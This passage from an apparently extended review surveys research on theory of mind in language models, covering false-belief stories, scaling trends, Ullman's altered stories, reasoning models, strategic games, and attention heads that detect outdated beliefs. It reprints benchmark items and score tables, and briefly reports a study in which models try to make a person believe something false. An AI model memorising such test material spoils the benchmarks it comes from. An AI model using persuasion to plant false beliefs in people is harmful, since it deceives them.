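Rivière and colleagues also checked whether the 13B model could follow the basic events of a story. It learned to answer questions about where the object was at the start and at the end before it learned to answer questions about beliefs, and it answered the location questions more accurately. This is the order one would expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts. The model could usually name the person who had moved the object, but when asked who had first put the object in its original place, it tended to name the wrong character. In the wine story,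 that would mean saying that Marta had put the wine in the garage.

One test asked about Marta's own belief. Marta moved the wine, so she knows it is in the fridge, whether or not David saw her move it. Yet after "Marta thinks", the 13B model on average gave the original place a higher probability than the fridge. It also favoured the original place more strongly when David had missed the move. A model that tracked each person's knowledge separately would not make this kind of error. The only other model that did was a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

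### Why the studies differ on data and post-training

Rivière and colleagues found that training volume matters a great deal, while Trott and colleagues found no significant effect. The difference probably comes from what each team compared. The 41 models are finished models from different families. Families trained on more tokens also differ in data and design, which makes the effect of the tokens hard to isolate. Apart from Pythia, all five families had trained on trillions of tokens, so few of the models were short of data.

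The statistical analysis of the 41 models also tested for a single effect of extra tokens across all model sizes. Rivière and colleagues found that extra tokens help a 13B model but not a 1B model, and an average over all sizes can hide that benefit.

Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in more than the amount of training text, which weakens the comparison between them. Comparing saved copies from a single OLMo 2 training run avoids this problem because the model's size stays fixed. These copies are the best evidence that more training helps, at least up to a few trillion tokens.

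Trott and colleagues found that instruction tuning made no significant difference, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training improved performance overall. The test format may be one reason for the disagreement, because a model tuned to answer questions may be at a disadvantage when it has to complete a sentence. When Trott and colleagues turned the passages into questions for the 21 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%. The best models did not improve, so the format explains only a little of the disagreement.

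A larger part of the answer may be that post-training helps with some passages and not others, which a single average can easily hide. Rivière and colleagues found that it clearly improved the 13B model's accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes to get" but barely changed its answers to passages with "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training helped the smaller OLMo 2 models with false beliefs and helped the 32B model least. On true-belief passages, post-training mostly had little effect, but it made the 32B model considerably worse.

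Across the model families that Kouwenhoven and colleagues studied, reasoning models did worse than other models on false-belief passages with "goes to get" and on true-belief passages. This does not show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the researchers took each answer from the model's next-word probabilities, without letting it write out the steps it had learned to use.

The results therefore give some support to the view that training goals matter more than size, but less than the calibration results do. Post-training changed how models handled particular kinds of passage, but it did not make OLMo 2 1B perform like OLMo 2 13B.

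### Children fail true-belief stories too

Many children go through a stage when they pass false-belief stories but fail true-belief ones. *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems* (Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy, 2022) describes a U-shaped curve for true-belief stories. Children under four pass them, begin to fail them at about the age when they start to pass false-belief stories, and pass them again only at around ten.

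Psychologists disagree about why. On one account, children of this age don't yet understand beliefs and rely on a simpler rule that people who can't see an object don't know where it is, and so will look in the wrong place. This rule gives the right answer in false-belief stories. But in the true-belief version of the wine story, David has gone out and come back and can't see into the fridge, so the rule predicts that he will go to the garage.

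On the other account, the children understand beliefs but the question confuses them. Everybody saw David watch the move, so asking where he will look seems pointless. The children assume it is a trick question and give the less obvious answer.

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two accounts on 165 children aged four to seven. Among those who had passed a false-belief story, children who heard the standard true-belief story got only 20% of the questions right. Other children heard a story with an extra character who had missed the move, and the experimenter asked about both characters. These children did well, because the question now made sense to ask. The simple rule can't explain their success. Both characters had left and come back, so a child following the rule would say that both will look in the wrong place.

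The psychologist William Fabricius, who defends the simple rule, disputes the result. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* replies that he misread the crucial condition, but accepts that changes related to his rule also help children answer correctly.

The wine story has the same structure as the standard version for children, so a model's failure on it does not by itself prove that the model can't represent beliefs. The model might have learned that writers rarely report what a character thinks unless the character is wrong, which would resemble the children's confusion about the question.

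The test with Marta counts against this generous reading, at least for OLMo 2 13B. When David misses the move, the passage contains one character who is right and one who is wrong, much like the version that helped the children, but the model did worse on Marta's belief in that case. The comparison isn't exact, because the children were asked about both characters and the model was asked about only one per passage. Asking models about both would be an easy and useful experiment.

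### Why the trend can't be extended to human level

The best of the 41 models scored 8.2 points below humans, and accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a model with roughly 140 billion parameters, about ten times as many as OLMo 2 13B, would match people, but the trend may not continue.

The estimate depends heavily on which model it starts from. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen, but their accuracy ranged from only 57.8% to 73.4%. On the trend from OLMo 2 13B, a 70-billion-parameter model would have scored about 80%. The same slope starting from Llama 3 70B, the best of the larger models, reaches the human score at about a trillion parameters.

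The slope is also uncertain, with a standard error of 2 points, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 points. If we extrapolate from OLMo 2 13B using slopes in that range, models would reach human-level accuracy at between about 60 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters.

The ranking of models can change from one study to another. Trott and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B beat OLMo 2 32B, but in the figures from Kouwenhoven and colleagues, the 32B model leads by 9 points. The two teams used the same passages but tested the models at different stages of training and calculated word probabilities slightly differently.

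*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results from 46 tests and found that scores improved predictably on only 18 as models got better at predicting text. On the others, scores fell, jumped suddenly, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Details of the set-up could also change the trend. On a test of common sense, scores rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in another that offered fewer answer choices.

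The human score depends on which participants were excluded. Trott, Jones and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing to say where the object really was at the start or end of the story. The remaining 613 scored 82.7%. If the researchers had kept everyone who named one of the two places, the score would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions were reasonable, because most of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither place, which suggests that people weren't paying attention. But the researchers kept the 14% of passages on which GPT-3 failed the same checks.

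A model could also match the human average of 82.7% without matching human ability. It would reach that score if it got only 31% of the true-belief passages that use "thinks" right, and every other passage right. A forecast should therefore track each kind of passage separately, or at least the difference between answers to true-belief and false-belief stories.

Finally, none of these models is close to the frontier. The largest has 72 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in 2024, has 671 billion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, though small changes to a test can still make them fail. It also describes research finding that models' internal representations of characters' beliefs became more reliable with size and instruction tuning.

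The trade-off between false and true beliefs may not continue in stronger models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to act to make someone believe something that was sometimes true and sometimes false. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief was false, and people also found false beliefs harder to create. Creating a false belief is a different task from recognising one, so this does not show that the model has overcome the bias from "thinks". But if the model had merely learned to expect people to be wrong, there would be no obvious reason for it to do worse with false beliefs.

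## Whether the social reasoning survives changed wording and new settings

A model that understands how people form beliefs should change its answer when a small edit to a story alters what a character knows. Soon after Kosinski first reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests, other researchers made such edits, and the model often gave the same answer as before. Reasoning models now handle most of the edits that GPT-3.5 got wrong. They are less reliable when they have to use a character's belief to predict behavior or to decide what to do themselves.

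### The transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) starts from Kosinski's story about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without seeing inside. Given the unfinished sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her, but the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

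When the unfinished sentence was changed to "She loves eating", the model favoured the right answer, with 58% for popcorn and 36% for chocolate. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but then found that he had typed an extra space between two sentences of the story, which made the model favour chocolate. Since an extra space can reverse an answer, a single success or failure on one wording is weak evidence about a model's social reasoning.

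Ullman tried four changes to the popcorn story and four to a Maxi-type story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. In all eight, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong belief a probability of at least 87%. It predicted that Sam would believe the label when she couldn't read, when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn, and even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. It predicted that John would think the cat was still in the basket when the containers were transparent, when the cat sat on top of the box in plain view, and when Mark had phoned to say he was moving it. It even predicted that Mark, who had moved the cat, would think it was still in the basket. OLMo 2 13B made the same kind of mistake about Marta and the wine.

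Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. He gives the example of a machine that answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply, because it has probably memorised the answers to the short problems. The comparison is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general grasp of belief. It is weaker evidence about the effects of scaling, since the next model might solve the harder problem. Ullman expected that later models might well pass his tests, but worried that they could do so by training on published examples like his.

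### Newer models that did worse

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) expanded Ullman's examples into a test of 183 questions. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. The researchers wanted to know whether language models were also relying on hints.

On Kosinski's original Maxi-type stories, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right. It got none right when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them. The older davinci-002 did better on those two changes, scoring 66.7% and 71.4%. These percentages come from few stories, because the Maxi-type part of the test has only 73 items.

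The drift towards the original place, described in the previous section, could explain much of this pattern, because the right answer in the transparent stories is the new place. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-4 also improved to 83.3% on stories in which someone tells the character about the move, where the right answer is again the new place. GPT-4 seems to have used the information when a story said the character was told, but not when the character only had to look.

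Shapira and colleagues suggest that a model might learn this because writers rarely mention beliefs that are obvious and true. They also suggest that post-training models to be helpful may lead them to treat every detail as important, including a misleading label that the character can't read.

### Whether an altered story is a fair test

A model could fail an altered story because it doesn't understand beliefs or because it lacks some other piece of common sense. To find out which, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues added one missing step at a time to 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers (*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, 2024). In one, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

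| Wording | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked helped, and saying that she recognised what she saw helped most. The row about recognising the label is a useful control because it is as long as the last row and differs from it very little. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful wording, so it must have lacked something else as well.

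Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns but still falls short of robust, human-like theory of mind. That seems right, because the last wording almost states what Anna knows, and working that out from what she can see is a large part of theory of mind. Ullman's test is therefore a fair test of whether a model can follow people's beliefs in ordinary stories, which rarely spell out that someone recognised ice cream. It is a less fair test of whether the model can reason from a belief once it has identified one.

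### What reasoning models can now do

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports the most detailed test of Ullman's changes on reasoning models. The researchers tested Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. They could switch off Claude's written reasoning, so they tested it with and without. The experiments are somewhat older than the paper, since they also appear in de Haan's August 2025 bachelor's thesis, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*.

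The models performed almost perfectly on established psychological tests, which included stories like Maxi's, stories involving lies, sarcasm and double bluffs, and long stories with several layers of belief. GPT-5 made one partial mistake across all the tests. However, such tests might have been in the training data, and some models' written reasoning identified a test as a "classic" false-belief test.

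The researchers therefore wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box full of toys with "Nike shoes" on the label. An answer earned full marks if both it and the reasoning were right, and half marks if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain. Averaged over the two questions in each story, the scores were:

| Change | Claude, reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, no reasoning |
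|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a false label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Character can't read | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Friend reveals the contents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the false label | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Object moved from on one thing to on another | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
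| Character hears about the move | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Five of the seven changes now cause little trouble, at least for Claude with its reasoning on. Almost every model failed on the other two. In the last of Claude's failures, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude said Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest the change is trivial only to someone who pictures the room and sees the flower in plain view.

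The wording of the story may be as much to blame. It says that Adu comes back and "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away" but, unlike Ullman's version, never says that he looks around. Someone who has just walked in might reasonably go to the chest, and the researchers report no scores for people on these stories. Scores of zero from otherwise capable models are a good reason to check the question, and trying it on a few dozen people would be cheap.

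### Better social reasoning or steadier reasoning

De Haan and his co-authors credit the gains mainly to steadier problem-solving, not to a new kind of social reasoning. They rely partly on work by Yue and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly helps a model find answers its base model could already reach in some attempts.

Claude's scores fit this view, because the version without reasoning still earned half marks wherever it did worse than the reasoning version. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and writes "Nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude first said that he would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that he had put the toys there. But its reply began "You're right to question this!", so the question may have hinted that the first answer was wrong. A better test, which the researchers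 suggest but did not run, would give a base model and its reasoning version many attempts at each story to see whether the reasoning version ever solves one that the base model never does.

Their favourable results seem to conflict with those of Kouwenhoven and colleagues, whose reasoning models did worse than others on true-belief stories. Those models had no chance to write out their reasoning. But letting a model reason doesn't always remove the bias towards assuming that characters are wrong. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a reworded version of ToMi, the computer-generated test that Sap and colleagues used:

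| Model | Reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 |
| o3-mini | low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28 |
| o3-mini | medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 29 |
| o3-mini | high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 |
| o1 | low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 35.5 |
| o1 | medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 41.5 |
| o1 | high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 46 |

If every answer names one of two places, the last column shows how much more often the model chooses the original place when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. Extra reasoning hardly changed this difference for o3-mini, but made the model more likely to answer as if characters were mistaken, whether or not they were. Extra reasoning did help o1 distinguish the two kinds of story.

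Reasoning can therefore make a model both more reliable and more biased. A model that writes out its steps is better at following a line of thought to the end, but if the story resembles a well-known test, that line of thought may be the wrong one. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the flower included the sentence "This is a classic false belief task".

### From knowing to predicting

Most false-belief tests ask what a character thinks or where they will look. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) also asked models to use that information in *SimpleToM*, a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The models must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying for it would be reasonable. Each question has two possible answers,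 so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Knows? | Will do? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always said that people like Mary didn't know, but more than a third of the time it predicted that they would act as if they did. In both model families with two sizes, the larger model was better at predicting behaviour but worse at judging whether it was reasonable. Llama-3.1 8B seems to have been guessing on the judgement question, while the 405B version was wrong nine times out of ten. It consistently called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she should have known about the mould.

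Here the models treated people who didn't know the truth as informed, the opposite of their error on Maxi-type stories, where they treated people who knew it as mistaken. A general tendency to attribute false beliefs therefore can't explain both errors. The models may predict false beliefs mainly when a story looks like a false-belief test, and otherwise base their predictions on the facts.

The near-perfect scores on the first question may also overstate the models' ability. In every story the person is unaware of the problem, so "no" is always the right answer. Llama-3.2 1B scored 91.8% on this question and the 3B version scored 62.1%, but it is unlikely that the smaller model understood people better. True-belief controls, in which Mary has opened the can, would show how much of the gap between knowing and predicting is real.

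When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person in a story knew, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 67% to 97%, and its accuracy at judging behaviour rose from 25% to 84%. The model could use the belief once it was written down. Asking it to think step by step helped less, because a model can write many steps without mentioning what the person knows. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without mentioning that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

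### Acting on what others will do

Predicting someone's behaviour is different from responding to it well. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the first literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, the reward a player misses by not making the best response to its partner:

regret per round = (1/T) · Σₜ (best possible reward − reward received)

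where T is the number of rounds. In their simplest game, a model plays rock-paper-scissors 100 times against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, perfect play earns 1 point a round with paper, and random play earns 0 on average, for a regret of 1.

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97, about as bad as playing at random. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Size made little difference among the chat versions, where regret was 0.90 with 7 billion parameters and 0.86 with 70 billion, a difference well within the margin of error.

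This failure may reflect a general weakness in decision-making rather than in social understanding. In another test, the researchers told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do, and the model's regret was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning program that started without knowing the rules. It had the information about its partner but failed to turn it into the winning move.

Reasoning training helped with that problem. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a regret of 0.07 against the fixed partner, even though it predicted only 64% of the partner's moves correctly. Its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner that responded to its moves, although it played well against a responsive partner in a coordination game. Riemer and colleagues take this as further evidence that a model can be good at literal theory of mind and poor at functional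 theory of mind, or the reverse.

### Games against people and programs

Playing with a partner that follows a fixed pattern takes little theory of mind, because the player only has to notice the pattern. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used opponents that reason about the player. Mentalization means working out what others believe and intend and using it to guide one's choices. The study compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models, counting each run as a participant.

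In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. When the researchers had these three models predict the employer's choice before each move, all three improved, and GPT-4.1 caught up with people.

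The models benefited from making predictions even when the predictions were poor. DeepSeek's average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini improved although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups of players that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more on average. Making a prediction each time may have helped partly by breaking up a routine that the employer could exploit.

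The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adapted to each program and did better than the human players. It had some advantages, since people had three seconds for each move, while GPT-5 could reason before answering and received the history of the game as text. Even so, adapting to all three programs is much better evidence of functional theory of mind than beating a partner who always plays rock.

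### Working with partners who know different things

Cooperation also requires a player to decide what its partners need to know. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put several agents in a simulated house. Each agent could enter only some rooms, knew some things that the others didn't, and could send a limited number of messages. A task might require one agent to move an object that only another could identify. The researchers accepted only tasks that agents could complete when they shared all their private information, so that clumsy handling of objects would not explain the failures.

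They also asked the agents at the end what their partners knew. These are average scores over three attempts:

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

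None of the seven models tested completed any hard task in all three attempts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this kind of mismatch a "knowing-doing gap", but the pattern was reversed for both Gemini models on the standard tasks. They completed tasks more often than they answered belief questions correctly, so they could often cooperate successfully without being able to say what their partners knew.

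The hard tasks were also designed to be hard. A program wrote them from examples, 90% of which leading models had already failed. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often models would fail at ordinary household jobs. The models' mistakes are more informative. Juneja and colleagues traced 93% of the failures they examined to poor coordination, such as withholding information that a partner needed or using their messages on the wrong agent.

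### Leading models in 2026

The broadest recent comparison uses SoMBench, a test of social reasoning from *ZenGen* (2026). Its 3,481 questions about 284 situations cover beliefs and emotions, conflict and negotiation, and social rules. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 4.8, got 72.1% right. GPT-5.4 scored 69.4%, GPT-5.5 69.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.5%. These results date from July 2026, and newer models may well do better.

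The questions were deliberately difficult, and about half were harder rewrites of others. Scores also depended heavily on the format, averaging 94% when models had to pick one answer but 56% when they had to pick every right answer from a list. Strict marking alone could account for much of that difference. A model that judged each of four options correctly 86% of the time would get all four right only 55% of the time.

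None of these studies compares leading models of known sizes within one family, because the companies don't publish the sizes. The closest substitute is Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, which SoMBench tested at four sizes:

| Qwen3 model | SoMBench score |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 42.7% |
| 14 billion | 46.0% |
| 32 billion | 49.4% |
| 235 billion (22 billion used per token) | 51.9% |

Larger models did better every time, by about 6 points for each tenfold increase in total parameters. At that rate, a Qwen3 model would need to be over a thousand times larger than the largest existing one to match Claude Opus 4.8. Much of the best models' lead must therefore come from something other than size, such as better data or post-training.

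Another test of the same model family shows no clear benefit from size. *OmniToM* (2026) tests how well models set out characters' beliefs explicitly. In one set of its scores, Qwen3 32B beat Qwen3 8B on three of seven kinds of task and lost on the other four. On false-belief tasks the two were almost level, at 51.4 and 51.1. Whether size helps seems to depend on which part of social reasoning a test measures.

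### Training for social reasoning directly

If post-training explains much of the lead, developers might improve social reasoning without a larger model. *ZenGen* tested this by choosing training examples that targeted a model's weaknesses. The model first imitated good answers, then learned from a teacher model's guidance on its own answers, and finally trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a detailed marking guide. The trained models beat the versions without this training across five tests of social reasoning. One with 27 billion parameters had the highest average score of all the models compared.

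Improvement on five tests is better evidence of a general skill than improvement on one. But the developers chose the training to fix weaknesses that testing had revealed, so we should expect some gain on similar questions. The team also raised scores without retraining in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, by giving models a running record of each character's mental state along with other help. As with the reminders about Mary, part of the difficulty was using the right belief at the right moment.

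Giving the trained models the inspection game or the household tasks would be a harder test of transfer, because neither resembles a question about a story. The skill one model gained by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning carried over to rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, but the model failed against one that responded to its moves.

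## Whether models have a working model of minds, including their own

A language model that answers questions about beliefs correctly might have learned how false-belief stories usually go, as critics of scaling suspect. Or it might have learned a general account of how people's thoughts and wishes lead them to act, as supporters expect from a system that predicts text well. Researchers can't tell which from test scores, so some check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and others trace the computation inside it.

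### Whether the answers fit together

Someone who understands minds can predict actions from beliefs and desires, and infer beliefs and desires from actions. If Jason wants an orange and thinks there is one in the basket, he will probably open the basket. If he walks past a box of apples to get to the basket, he probably doesn't want an apple. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o draws both kinds of conclusion from a single general understanding of minds, even if that understanding differs from ours.

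In their first setting, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he may dislike one of the fruits. The researchers wrote out all 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents, and asked GPT-4o which container he would open.

Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes. That is true in 15% of the combinations. GPT-4o's predictions matched a program that follows this rule better than they matched simpler programs, including one that always chooses the box.

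The second setting replaces fruit with films. Someone at a festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every case corresponds to one of Jason's, with waiting in place of walking. The full rule still fitted GPT-4o's predictions best, but less closely than in the first setting, and the correlation between its predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. When GPT-4o inferred beliefs and desires from actions, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs and only 0.18 for desires.

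The two settings differ, however. If the box holds both fruits, Jason can take the one he likes. Someone who hates action films can't watch only the romantic parts of an action romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure romance. A perfectly consistent reasoner that allowed for this difference would show a correlation of about 0.78 between its predictions in the two settings. GPT-4o's correlation is well below that, at 0.48, so the difference explains only part of its inconsistency.

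Another test avoids the problem by staying within one setting. Suppose GPT-4o reads that Jason opened the basket and infers that he dislikes apples. If it is then told that he dislikes apples and has the same beliefs, it should predict that he will open the basket. The researchers expected near-perfect agreement between such answers, but GPT-4o fell short, and they conclude that it has no single model connecting mental states to behaviour. However, they compared its answers with rules and with each other, not with people's answers to the same questions, so near-perfect agreement may be too high a standard.

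We can learn little about scale from these results because they cover one model of undisclosed size, in a version from May 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to perform similarly, but they acknowledge that larger ones trained on more data might develop a theory of mind. They also took GPT-4o's answers from its next-word probabilities. Newer models that write out their reasoning might be more consistent, as they were on most of Ullman's altered stories.

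### A detector for out-of-date information

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside a model to see how it gets the right answer. They mainly studied the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers. An attention head is a small component that picks out earlier tokens in the text and brings information forward from them.

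In one of the stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In the control, Alice sees Bob move the truck.

The researchers ran the model on pairs of stories, copied one head's output from the first story into the second, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed. In some pairs, Alice's belief was out of date in only one story, but the researchers swapped the streets so that both stories had the same right answer. In other pairs, the right answers differed, but Alice's belief was out of date in both stories or in neither. Comparing the two kinds of pair separates the heads that register whether her belief is out of date from the heads that supply the answer.

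They were mostly different heads. Those in layers 29 to 35 signalled whether Alice's belief still matched the world. Heads in layers 36 to 46 then retrieved the name of a street. When the researchers removed the mismatch signal from false-belief stories, the retrieving heads attended to the new street instead of the old one. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

The same heads responded to out-of-date photographs. If someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it, the picture still shows Elm Avenue, just as Alice still believes the truck is there. The heads also responded to computer code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes, whereas `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

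To test whether the signal was really the same, the researchers took it from one kind of task and added it to 22 mismatch-detecting heads during another. The table shows how far each signal shifted the model's answers, as a percentage of the shift from a signal taken from the same kind of task:

| Source of the signal | Answers about beliefs | Answers about photographs | Answers about code |
|---|---|---|---|
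| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The photograph signal changed the model's answers about Alice slightly more than a signal from belief stories did. The other transfers were weaker, perhaps partly because the researchers chose the 22 heads for their effect on beliefs.

### Whether a general mechanism is enough

The model may have no special understanding of minds, since it handles Alice much as it handles a photograph. People seem to treat the two differently. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, and many neuroscientists take this as evidence that the brain has mechanisms dedicated to reasoning about minds.

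On the other reading, a false-belief task requires only a general ability to keep an old version of the facts separate from the current one. Some evidence from people also suggests this. In 1990 the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik reported that preschoolers have trouble with out-of-date photographs as well as false beliefs, and researchers still dispute how specialised the brain region is.

The second reading seems right for stories as simple as Alice's, but it may not extend much further. A photograph doesn't change after it is taken, but Alice can look around, hear about the move from a friend, or refuse to believe him. A model needs to work out how such events change her belief before it can tell whether the belief is out of date, and Sahin and colleagues did not trace that step. They also used only two possible answers and asked about one character's belief at a time. A useful next test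 would give Alice and Bob different outdated beliefs, because a general mismatch signal doesn't identify whose belief is wrong. A model that detects a mismatch but attaches it to the wrong person might make the mistake OLMo 2 13B made about Marta, who had moved the wine herself.

The finding still supports the scaling view in one respect, because if a model can learn to track outdated information from code and other material, it gets far more practice than the rare false beliefs in ordinary text provide. It also counts against the idea that the model had only memorised stories about people who leave rooms, though Sahin and colleagues warn that the regularity of their stories may still let the model use a more abstract shortcut. They found a similar division of labour in a second model, Gemma 2 27B, but did not compare models of different sizes within a family.

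### Knowing that one may not know

A model that reports 80% confidence in an answer is making a claim about itself. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand other people's minds. If models worked that way, those that are good at tracking what others know should also be good at tracking what they themselves know.

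*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) used a text-based game to test both abilities in 28 models and ten people. The model plays with a teammate, B, against C and D. It reads a story about who enters and leaves a room and what they put in its containers. It then learns which player must name what is in one container to earn a point for their team. Before the question, the model can ask another player what a container holds or tell another player, losing half a point either way, or it can pass without losing any.

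In the self-knowledge task, the model has to answer the question itself. If it stayed in the room, it should pass. If it left while others remained, someone may have changed the contents, so it should ask B, who knows what they are. A model that always passes scores 50%.

Ackerman also tried a version that replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. These are the average scores of seven of the more capable models, answering without written reasoning:

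| What the model has to recognise | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate knows them | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% |
| Whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% |

Five of the seven, including GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6, scored exactly 50% on self-knowledge with the story and 100% with the list. They could act on their own ignorance when the game made it explicit, but they didn't recognise it from the story. Asking in words helped only a little. Six of the models were right 95% of the time about whether B knew for certain what was in the container, but only 62% of the time about whether they themselves knew.

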